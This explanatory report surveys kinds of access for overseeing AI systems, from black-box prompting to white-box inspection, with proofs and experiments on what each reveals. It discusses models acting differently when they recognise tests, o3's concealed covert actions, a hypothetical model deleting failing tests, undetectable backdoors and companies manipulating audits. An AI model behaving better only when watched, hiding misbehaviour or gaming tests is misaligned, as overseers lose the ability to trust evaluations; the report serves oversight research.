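# Access levels for AI oversight: who can inspect a system, and what their permissions let them learn

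## Who can see an AI system, and what kinds of access there are

Oversight of an AI system depends on someone examining it and reporting what they found. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers) keep most of those models on their own servers, and they mostly decide who may examine a model, which parts of it, and for how long. Customers get a chat window or a programming interface. Outside testers sometimes get more, usually shortly before a release, and some employees get more still. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) uses the term *model access* for how people and organisations can interact with a model or inspect aspects of it. Oversight also requires access to things around the model, such as its training data, the logs of what it did and the people who built it.

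### One model, three observers

Suppose a company has trained a model but not released it. For four months it has used the model to write and review its own code, including code for training the next model. The public does not know the model exists. A regulator has heard of it through a line in a company filing but has no way to inspect it. An outside testing organisation, the evaluator, has a contract that lets it send the model prompts for two weeks and read the answers.

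The case is invented, but its setting is realistic. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites growing evidence that companies already run systems internally, sometimes for long periods before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes developers as increasingly relying on highly capable models for their own engineering and research.

Members of the public could learn almost nothing about this model. They can test the company's released products, which might contain a flaw that the model wrote into the company's code, but they could not trace that flaw to the model. When a released system misbehaves, users complain and companies often respond. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that this pressure is absent when a system stays in-house.

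The regulator can at least write to the company, compare the reply with the filing, and look for a legal power that covers the model, but it cannot check whether the reply is true. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how companies use them, so oversight needs information "that only oversight could compel".

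By prompting the model, the evaluator can learn a good deal about its behaviour, including whether it will write malicious software on request, how hard a programming task it can finish, and whether it cuts corners when a test fails. But more prompting would not reveal what the model did during its four months of work, which parts of the codebase it could change, or whether the company's monitoring raised any alarms, because that information is in the company's logs and settings.

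An *uninformed party*, such as the public here, does not know that the system or activity exists. An *informed party without access*, such as the regulator, knows it exists but cannot monitor it. A *privileged observer*, such as the evaluator, may inspect something that the public cannot.

A party's position depends on which fact is in question. The evaluator is privileged about how the model answers prompts. But if nobody has mentioned that the company keeps logs of the model's coding work, the same evaluator is an uninformed party about those logs. If the contract names the logs but withholds them, the evaluator is an informed party without access. By contrast, evaluators who worked inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to investigate an incident could not query the model involved, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. For some facts,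 nobody is privileged. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that information about what happens when people use AI tools in real settings is held by the organisations that deploy them, and that often no one collects it.

### Five kinds of access

The usual names for kinds of access come from software testing and security. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added two of their own. Their definitions don't depend on the argument in the paper's title. We can illustrate every kind of access with the worry that a model is *sycophantic*, meaning that it panders to the views of whoever is talking to it.

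**Black-box access** lets an observer send a system inputs of their choice and analyse the outputs. For example, an observer can test for sycophancy by asking the same question twice, claiming to be conservative the first time and liberal the second, and comparing the answers.

**Grey-box access** adds a limited view of a model's inner workings, such as its *activations* (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) or its *sampling probabilities*. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every candidate. An observer who can read these probabilities might find that the user's stated politics lowered the probability of one answer from 80 to 60 per cent, even though it remained the most likely answer. Probabilities also help observers detect rare outputs. If a model gives a harmful token a probability *p*, a tester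 who only samples outputs will miss it in *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a token with a 1 per cent chance, a hundred attempts will miss it about 37 per cent of the time. A grey-box observer can read the 1 per cent directly, but only for the prompts they think to try.

**White-box access** is full access to the system, including its *weights* (the numbers set by training), activations and *gradients* (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter a result), and the ability to *fine-tune* the model (train it further). In the sycophancy case, Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell from the model's internal representations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can do so, that is stronger evidence against this type of sycophancy than any set of sampled answers. Fine-tuning on a few examples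 can bring back harmful abilities that a developer had tried to remove, so an observer who is allowed to fine-tune the model can look for abilities that ordinary prompting does not reveal.

**De facto white-box access** lets an observer run arbitrary analyses on the model indirectly, without being able to copy its weights. The observer could write the code for the same classifier, send it to the developer's servers and get back only the result. In one proposed version, the observer develops the test on a mock model they can access completely, then submits it to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues class this as grey-box access that is very close to white-box, and in their comparison it permits every technique that white-box access does except copying the parameters. They note that a small subset of the weights reveals little, but the product of weights and the activations that feed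 into them may allow someone to reconstruct the parameters, so deciding which results may leave the server takes some care.

**Outside-the-box access** covers information about how developers built a system and how people use it, such as methods, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, and internal test findings. With it, an observer worried about sycophancy could find out who rated the model's answers during training and whether they were a narrow group. Auditors of widely used training datasets have found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that others had overlooked.

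Kinds of access can't all be ranked on a single ladder, because outside-the-box access doesn't fit on it. Someone can have all of a model's weights without being able to evaluate its training data, or have the training data without being able to query the model. Kembery and colleagues similarly object to describing access as a "spectrum", which can suggest that usefulness increases with openness. They add that the boundaries between kinds of access are not strict, since users may be able to extract information about one component of a model through their access to another.

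De facto white-box access is one application of an older idea, *structured access*. Shevlane (2022) introduced the term in *Structured Access* for a controlled, arm's-length interaction between an AI system and its user. He built on "structured transparency", which concerns who should be able to know what, and when. Its standard example is a sniffer dog that signals explosives in a bag without revealing the other contents. Shevlane added that software is both a tool and a piece of information, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. This requires *use controls*, which limit who may use the system and for what, and *modification and reproduction controls*, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. His early example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered through an interface to approved users. The main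 aim at that stage was to prevent misuse by customers, although Shevlane already suggested that academics could run tests on the internals of private models. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial users had, and the option of letting a neutral third party decide which uses to permit. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) then focused on outside research. Bucknall and Trager reviewed the literature and interviewed researchers to find the "minimally sufficient access" for each line of safety work, and recommended that developers build research interfaces to provide it.

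### Access levels AL1 to AL3

A reader told that an evaluator had "grey-box access" still doesn't know how long the evaluator had it or what the developer explained. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines levels that combine access to the model, information about the model, and time. Each level includes everything in the one before. The paper starts from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but leaves the word largely undefined.

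| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting before release; checkpoints (versions saved during training); versions without training to refuse harmful requests; the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning); the option to switch safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the system prompt (standing instructions) and the tools the model can use; the developer's assertions about its own tests; safety measures, with the design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days |
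| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model samples its output; token probabilities; the responses of safety filters | Non-public configurations for tools and data access; settings used when the model runs; detailed methods behind the developer's tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards an objective that the evaluator defines; full access to the safety filters | Detailed contents of datasets and how the developer curated them; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

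The paper suggests that AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 a release with a significant increase in capability, and AL3 a release decision that depends on the result. It matches the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

The evaluator in the hypothetical case doesn't have even AL1 access. Two weeks is ten business days, half the minimum, and the contract lets the evaluator send prompts and read answers but provides no chain of thought, alternative versions or documents. The term "black-box access" would describe this arrangement accurately without indicating any of these shortfalls.

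More of one dimension can only partly make up for less of another, according to the paper. Token probabilities save some time by reducing the number of samples needed for a statistically sound result. But a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, remains very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator with the full dataset. Extra documents are less useful when nobody has time to read them.

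The levels are not precisely defined. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information about what companies provide, and they say the Code leaves room for other readings. They call AL1 "minimal information", but it includes performance figures for safety filters, which their own scheme ranks one step higher. They also count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that need white-box or de facto white-box access. The same term could therefore describe different arrangements in two evaluation reports, so a list of what the evaluator could do is more useful to readers than the label.

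### The parts of a permission

Kembery and colleagues classify access by which aspect of the model is available, how it may be used, and which group may use it. For a given group, a permission for oversight sets out what its members may inspect, by what means, for how long and under what supervision, and whether they may publish.

The *object* is whatever the observer may examine, such as one version of a model, a safety filter on its own, stored logs or a staff member who agrees to an interview. The *means* is what the observer may do with the object. Bucknall and Trager distinguish sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals and modifying them, and they add a category for background information such as training data. An observer who can view a model's activations can see which ones accompany a behaviour, but one who can also change them can test whether they cause it.

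*Duration* covers volume as well as dates, since two weeks of unlimited queries allows more than two weeks at fifty queries a day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that access to the most sensitive technical material be both time-bounded and rate-limited, because a cap on queries makes large-scale copying harder. It cites as a precedent the rate-limited view of hidden reasoning that OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, for tests of the models o3 and o4-mini.

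*Supervision* means the controls on the observer during the work. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments lists company-managed devices, escorts, activity logs, limits on copies taken offsite, and rules for storing or deleting an evaluator's notes. Developers have reason to want these controls, since an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or security weaknesses. But an escort may keep an evaluator from following up something unexpected, and a developer that controls the evaluator's notes has some control over the findings.

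Outsiders depend most on the *right to publish*. As Shevlane observes about information, once somebody has learned a fact, whoever shared it cannot take it back, and the recipient can easily pass it on. Developers therefore set confidentiality terms before they grant access. Charnock and colleagues set out four grades of disclosure about an assessment: no public mention of it, a statement only that it took place, a summary report, and a detailed report with evidence. They also describe an exit clause that lets the developer block a report, though the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review. Confidentiality can also cover the terms of access. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, someone writing as a member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, said that to their knowledge METR had made no public statement about its levels of access, except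 for models whose evaluations it had already published. When asked whether staff were barred from discussing the subject, the commenter could not remember the exact policy.

In the invented case, the object is one version of the model, the means is prompting, the duration is two weeks, the company logs every query, and the evaluator may publish a summary after the company reviews it. Suppose the company changed only the object, and let the evaluator search logs of the company's internal use of the model instead. The evaluator could then find out what the model had done to the company's code, but could no longer test how it responds to anything new.

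### From developer to evaluator to public

Most people learn about an unreleased model at second or third hand. Suppose that in the second week the evaluator finds that the model deleted the failing test in 12 of 200 attempts to repair code. The evaluator is not allowed to read the company's logs, so it cannot check whether the model has done the same in the company's own code. The draft report gives the rate of 6 per cent and says that the evaluator could not examine internal use. The company is allowed to remove commercially sensitive material, and it cuts both the description of the tasks and the rate. The public reads that the model "occasionally takes shortcuts in coding", and so does the regulator, unless the contract names it as a recipient of the full report.

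Each party in this chain can pass on only what its permissions let it learn and disclose. An evaluator can still learn things the developer doesn't know, because tests produce new facts. Charnock and colleagues report that the first embedded assessment, by METR at Anthropic, found vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. But evaluators can make such discoveries only where they have access, and their right to publish determines who else hears about them.

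An evaluator may not get the data it needs if the agency running a system depends on someone else for that data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was responsible for an algorithmic system but relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about it. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide it in credible, complete and timely form, which impeded later audits.

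Some narrowing along the chain is deliberate. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full findings to the company under assessment and an oversight body, and also to a regulator or court when the company has to take corrective action. Bodies that settle disputes would get the parts relevant to their case. A business that uses another company's model would learn how the model performs in the business's own setting, but not the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies would receive anonymous, aggregated results. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* divides information more simply, with high-level or redacted summaries for the public and more sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties.

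Under any such scheme, readers of a public summary have trouble telling what an omission means. If the summary mentions no sabotage, the evaluator may have searched thoroughly and found none, lacked the means to search, or found some and had the passage redacted. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. Charnock and colleagues, writing about embedded assessments, want evaluators to state whether redactions materially affect their conclusions, and would not let a developer remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to list what the evaluators could not assess because they lacked information. They would also treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding access. Under that rule, the evaluator in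 the invented case could report how the model behaved on the prompts it tried, but would have to report "insufficient evidence" on everything the model had done in the company's code.

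## Arguments and proofs about what each kind of access can establish

The evaluator in the invented case could only prompt the unreleased model. Researchers disagree about how much anyone can establish with that access. The disagreement is partly about policy and partly about mathematics, and proofs settle some of the mathematical points.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues' first argument against black-box audits is that auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which prompts matter. Their guesses tend to miss failures that look nothing like ordinary use, such as *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), *adversarial inputs* (inputs optimised to make a system fail) and backdoors.

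An auditor who tests a system with prompts can prove that a failure exists by finding one harmful answer. But even a thousand harmless answers prove nothing about how the system will answer the next prompt, unless the auditor assumes that untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

Outputs can also mislead an auditor about the inputs they tested. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to them. Asking a language model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations tend not to match its actual reasoning. An auditor who sees only the finished product also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

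Casper and colleagues argue that deeper access gives auditors more ways to find failures. With gradients, an auditor can search directly for inputs that make the model fail. Many black-box attacks are roundabout versions of this search. Several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient-based attack on an open model and trying the result on the closed one. Auditors can also alter a model's activations directly, which may cause a failure even if they would never have found the text that triggers it. If they have the developer's test reports, they can spend their time on tests that nobody has run.

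An auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box technique, such as sending prompts. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone and are "necessary but not sufficient for rigor". They also worry that weak audits create unjustified trust and set a precedent that later rules might copy.

The argument is stronger for finding failures than for ruling them out. A gradient search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. Ruling out a failure would require a thorough understanding of the model's internal computations, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that scaling such analysis remains an open problem.

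*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares how much auditors can learn about the system people will actually use from four things: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights) and the trained model. The same data, procedure or skeleton can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so a skewed dataset is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show how the finished system behaves. Only the trained model can show that, and black-box access is the weakest form of access to it. Cen and Alur therefore conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access.

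Cen and Alur also think black-box access has merits. A black-box audit is *model-agnostic*, meaning the auditor can repeat the same test after the developer changes the architecture, provided that the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Auditors can try situations that have not yet arisen, before release if necessary, and the company reveals little about how the system works. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. They write that an AI system's answers are guaranteed to be faithful to its behaviour in practice, whereas members of a human hiring panel could misreport their preferences if an auditor asked them to rate applications again.

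Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide when an auditor needs more access. They write a rule as a function *g*, and a system *f* complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. An auditor who presumes compliance has to find enough evidence to reject that presumption, so the company gains by disclosing little. Presuming non-compliance instead gives the company a reason to hand over evidence. Their main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. An auditor with a suitable set of applicants can calculate those rates from the tool's outputs, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for stronger access.

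The two papers disagree less than their main claims suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits miss some things, including the developer's intentions and working practices, and cite Casper and colleagues on the value of deeper access for correcting faults. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful.

Casper and colleagues differ from Cen and Alur over what auditors usually need to find out. Sampling works well for estimating rates. For example, a thousand randomly chosen applicants are enough to estimate a selection rate to within about three percentage points. But Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with a system's worst behaviour, and one of Cen and Alur's own examples is a rule that the maximum harm over a set of inputs must stay below a limit. Sampling can't confirm compliance with that rule, because the worst input may be one that nobody tried.

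Cen and Alur also disagree with Casper and colleagues over who should justify a request for more access. Cen and Alur want the parameters of the test to determine access, because broad access can expose trade secrets and auditors can't tailor a scalable procedure to every system. Casper and colleagues think secure facilities and contracts can control such leaks.

One factual disagreement is about whether the answers are faithful. Cen and Alur claim they are, but this holds only if neither the company nor the model behaves differently during an audit. Casper and colleagues warn that companies may do so, and Cen and Alur leave protection against manipulation to future work.

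### How many prompts does it take to find a rare failure?

If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each query, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 queries, 1,000 queries give about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and 10,000 give about 63 per cent. A 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000 queries.

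Srivastava (2026), in the single-author preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, states that ln(1/η)/*p* queries are enough to find a failure with probability at least 1 − η, where *p* is the chance that a single query triggers it. For a 95 per cent chance of finding the failure, the auditor needs roughly 3/*p* queries, since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.

By the same arithmetic, an auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 queries can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A product that answers ten million queries a day could still fail nearly 3,000 times a day.

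All of this assumes that the test queries are independent and resemble those that users send. Ten thousand rewordings of one prompt may amount to little more than a single test. *p* also depends on how somebody chooses the prompts, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow. A customer in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip.

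Srivastava writes ε for the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and δ for the share in deployment. Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000 and δ is 1 in 10. Ten thousand random test prompts then have about a 10 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once, while fifty random interactions in deployment have a more than 99 per cent chance. He proves that any method of analysing *m* random test results has a worst-case expected error of at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where *L* is the difference in harm between triggered and ordinary behaviour. With these numbers and *L* = 1, this minimum is about 2.3 percentage points when the auditor is trying to distinguish a risk of zero from a risk of ten points.

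The bound shrinks to the scale of ε if the auditor may choose each prompt based on earlier answers. To show that a large risk can stay hidden from such an auditor, Srivastava has to assume that the deployment environment produces the trigger from a secret the auditor can't feasibly compute. Snow isn't secret, so an auditor who thinks of it can test for it. The severe result therefore applies to triggers that nobody thinks of or that somebody has hidden on purpose.

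If the system can recognise a test, the test itself works as a trigger for good behaviour. A model that recognises every test and behaves well in each will never fail during an audit, however many queries the auditor runs. If it recognises nine tests in ten, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 drops to 1 in 100,000 during the audit, and the auditor needs about 300,000 queries for the same 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. The auditor usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, so they can't correct for this.

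### Access as information

We can treat any kind of access as a *signal* that the observer receives and that depends on the system. An observer can distinguish two systems only if they would produce different signals, or the same signals with different frequencies. Suppose two models differ only in their response to one phrase. An evaluator who never sends that phrase will get the same transcripts from both, so no analysis of those transcripts can tell the models apart.

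The *total variation distance* (*TV*) measures how much the two systems differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always different). It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of results. If both systems are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible analyst will pick the wrong one with probability ½(1 − *TV*). At a distance of 0.1, that is 45 per cent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

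Each kind of access lets inspectors distinguish different possibilities. By prompting a model, they can learn whether it writes malicious software on request or refuses. They can't learn from prompts whether its developer knew about a flaw, but internal test reports might show this. If two models give the same answers through different internal processes, inspectors can tell them apart by examining their activations, but not by prompting them.

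In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one signal is better than another for every purpose. Signal A is more informative than signal B if someone with A could produce B by discarding parts of A or adding noise, without learning anything more about the system. An ideal decision maker then expects to do at least as well with A as with B, whatever the decision and the stakes. Conversely, if A is at least as good as B for every decision, B can be produced from A in this way.

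In Blackwell's ordering, white-box access is at least as informative as prompting, because anyone with the weights can run the model and generate its outputs. To reproduce the finished product, they would also need the surrounding filters. But the ordering is only partial, so some kinds of access can't be ranked against each other. Outside-the-box access can't be ranked against prompting, for example, because nobody can derive a company's internal emails from its model's answers, or the answers from the emails.

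Extra information can't hurt the ideal decision maker, who knows exactly what each signal implies and can ignore whatever is useless, but a real auditor has to learn from examples what an activation pattern means. Suppose an auditor has 200 answers, each labelled as honest or a lie, and 10,000 activation values for every answer. Even if none of the values is related to lying, about 100 of them will pass a statistical test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate. A lie detector built on those 100 would do well on the 200 examples and fail on new ones. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that more access was not always better when their detectors were tested on kinds of lie that were not in the training data.

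Blackwell's result also assumes that the system stays the same whatever the auditor inspects. But a company that knows what an auditor will inspect can prepare for it, and several proofs cover that case.

### Companies that can change their answers

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a company that answers every audit question truthfully and then swaps its model. The model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor wants to know the *demographic parity gap*, the difference in approval rates between two groups. After the audit, the company may install any model of the declared type that gives the same answers to the questions already asked, since the auditor could ask those again. They examine how much this swap could change the gap.

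Godinot and colleagues call the largest possible difference the *diameter*. The gap runs from −1 to +1, so the diameter is at most 2. If the company's type of model can fit any pattern of answers, the diameter is 2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₀), where *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the shares of each group's possible inputs that the auditor has queried. The diameter is therefore 1.8 when the auditor has queried a tenth of each group's possible inputs, and 1 when the auditor has queried half.

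The formula depends on the number of questions but not on which questions are asked, so no strategy for choosing them, even an adaptive one, can do better than random sampling with the same share from each group. When any pattern of decisions is possible, the decision on one applicant provides no information about the decision on the next.

Real models can't fit every pattern, so Godinot and colleagues prove a similar result for models that can match any audit set of up to a certain size while staying accurate elsewhere, as large models often can. They also tested four families of model, from linear models to gradient-boosted trees, on three datasets, with audits covering a tenth of the data. The better a model could fit arbitrary labels, the more the company could change the gap after the audit. The diameter came close to its maximum of 2 on two of the datasets, but the effect was weaker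 on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

Random sampling still gives a good estimate of the gap in the model that answered the questions, but it doesn't assure the auditor about the model that comes next. The proof covers only yes-or-no classifiers and measures of parity between groups, so it doesn't directly apply to conversations with a language model. Godinot and colleagues hope to persuade regulators to ask for more than black-box access. But an auditor who inspected the weights once would be just as vulnerable to a later swap, unless they could also check that the deployed model was the one they had inspected.

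A less scrupulous company could falsify its answers during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that to hide an excess gap of *d*, the company has to change at least *d* × *n*min answers, where *n*min is the number of audit questions about the smaller group. In an audit of 400 questions split equally between two groups, it can hide an excess gap of 0.01 by changing two answers.

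The auditor can plant questions whose true answers they already know. But if the company gives two false answers in 400, twenty planted questions would expose it only about 10 per cent of the time, even if the company couldn't tell them from the rest.

Godinot and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no access to the model's internals. The company has to answer a much larger set of questions, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. Because the company doesn't know which answers the auditor retrieves, it has to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing, and the auditor is then much more likely to catch it with the planted questions. They motivate the idea with a 2025 Reuters report about scam advertisements in Japan. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used in its public advertising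 library, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements that came up.

White-box access also has limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that no efficient test based on queries will find an input where the backdoored version differs from the original. For some training methods, and assuming certain other mathematical problems are hard, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with the full weights and training data. Nobody has extended this white-box result to every training method, but it rules out a general guarantee that inspecting a model's internals will reveal a planted flaw.

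### Models that recognise tests

Even when the company is honest, the model may have *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because of evaluation awareness. Recent models sometimes remark in their chain of thought that they seem to be in a test, and they sometimes behave better when they think so. More capable models will probably get better at hiding this suspicion. A model that was also deceptive could then look harmless in tests and act differently after release. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to examine activations, where the suspicion may show up even if the model never writes it down.

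Apollo and OpenAI found direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. They edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it took *covert actions*, meaning misbehaviour that it concealed. When they removed passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. So the tests understated the problem substantially, although o3 still misbehaved in about one case in eight with those passages left in. The experiment required the ability to read and edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't provide, but it didn't require access to activations.

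The case for access to activations rests mainly on Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8 per cent of cases. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5 per cent, using *probes* (small models trained to read a property from another model's activations) and a tool that translates activations into words. A different tool, the natural language autoencoder, showed signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time, although the model never explicitly said it was being tested.

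By definition, nobody could have found these cases by reading what the model wrote. They may not all be real, though. A detector that wrongly flagged 6 per cent of transcripts would produce a figure close to 6.5 per cent even if the model had recognised almost none of the tests, and Apollo's essay gives no false-alarm rates. A model can also recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour.

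Changing a model's internal activity gives firmer evidence than only reading it. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't make this comparison, because they can't know whether the model still recognises a realistic prompt as a test. Suppressing a pattern may also disturb other parts of the model's processing, so a careful evaluator would suppress unrelated patterns of similar strength and check whether behaviour changed just as much.

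Apollo also claims that activations are harder to suppress through training than outputs are. This is plausible, but the essay cites no measurement of it, and it might not hold if the developer had trained the model against the detector. Probes are also trained on known examples, so they can miss a form of awareness that those examples don't contain.

Srivastava scores a probe's quality, γ, from 0 to 1 and proves that (18/γ²*e*²) ln(12/η) samples are enough to estimate the deployment risk to within *e*, with a probability of error of at most η. For an estimate within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 39,000 samples for a perfect probe and about 158,000 for a probe of quality 0.5. His white-box evaluator can also draw samples from real deployment, which his black-box evaluator can't do, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the value of seeing inside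 the model.

Evaluators might address part of Apollo's worry in another way, by building tests from logs of real tasks, which would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. This is the same idea as hiding the audit questions from a dishonest company. It requires outside-the-box access, whether or not evaluators can also see the model's activations.

Apollo tells evaluators to assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects every black-box result. This goes further than its evidence. If a model completes a dangerous task during a test, it is capable of that task, whether or not it suspected it was being tested. Awareness mainly weakens the results of tests that find no dangerous behavior, which sampling already supports least.

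Apollo is one of the evaluators that would receive the access it recommends. Its list includes the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safety measures, activations, and the ability to suppress awareness wherever the developer has built a tool for it. Apollo also asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own tests relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. The case for this request doesn't depend on the detectors being accurate, because without such access no outsider could check whether Anthropic's 6.5 per cent was too high or too low.

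## Experiments that vary an auditor's access, data and computing power

Apollo argues for white-box access but leaves open how much access an audit needs, and whether an auditor without white-box access could compensate by asking more questions. In 2026, Goyal and colleagues ran experiments on this, treating access, data and computing power as resources and measuring how far an auditor can replace one with another.

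### Training a probe for every combination

The auditor in these experiments is a probe, here a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can get from a model and returns a verdict. The researchers start with a task whose right answers they know, such as telling lies from honest replies, and choose a way to score the probe. They then set a range for each resource:

- *Access* starts with the model's final answer, then adds the raw score or probabilities behind it, then the model's hidden layers. A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and the access levels work backwards from the layer nearest the output.
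- *Data* is the number of queries or transcripts.
- *Compute* is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

The lie-detection task has eight levels of access, seven amounts of data and five probe sizes, or 280 combinations for each language model. The researchers train a probe 64 times at every combination, with different random splits and starting points.

Finally, they plot the scores and draw contour lines through combinations that score equally well. If a line runs from a lot of access and little data to little access and a lot of data, the two resources can replace each other, and the line shows how much of one makes up for having less of the other. If the lines run parallel to the compute axis, a bigger probe doesn't improve the score.

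Only someone who already has full access and the right answers can make this map. The evaluator in the invented case couldn't make one for the unreleased model, but could use a map of similar models to decide what to ask for.

Each score is a lower bound, because a better-designed probe might get more out of the same resources. This makes comparisons between access levels less certain, since the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound. The measured value of access to hidden layers would shrink with a better method of reading text and grow with a better method of reading hidden layers.

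### Fairness: the answers are enough

In the first task, which resembles the audits that New York's hiring law requires, the probe estimates the gap between a classifier's approval rates for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on its own synthetic data with five inputs, one of which marked the group. They rewarded some classifiers for a large gap and penalised others for one, so the gaps varied widely. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others. For each classifier, the probe received 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, along with the responses.

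Full access to the hidden layers cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 means a model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10.

Access adds little here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. An auditor can calculate it from the answers alone, and mainly needs more of them. Suppose the true approval rate is 50 per cent in both groups. If the auditor simply counts approvals among two applicants from each group, the estimated gap will typically be off by about 50 percentage points. The error falls to about ten points with fifty applicants from each group, and to one point with about 5,000 from each.

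Extra compute probably wouldn't bring the same benefit in a real fairness audit, because the auditor can subtract one average from another without a large neural network. The probe had to learn that calculation from examples, and with 100 queries its input was 5,450 numbers long. At that length, the three smallest probe sizes could have only one or two units in each layer. Larger probes did better partly because they had wider layers.

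### Answers that belong to a different input

In the second task, the company cheats by answering the auditor's query about one applicant with the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small synthetic classifiers for this task. For each applicant, they picked as a substitute the most similar applicant who got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The probe had to judge single responses from classifiers that weren't in its training data.

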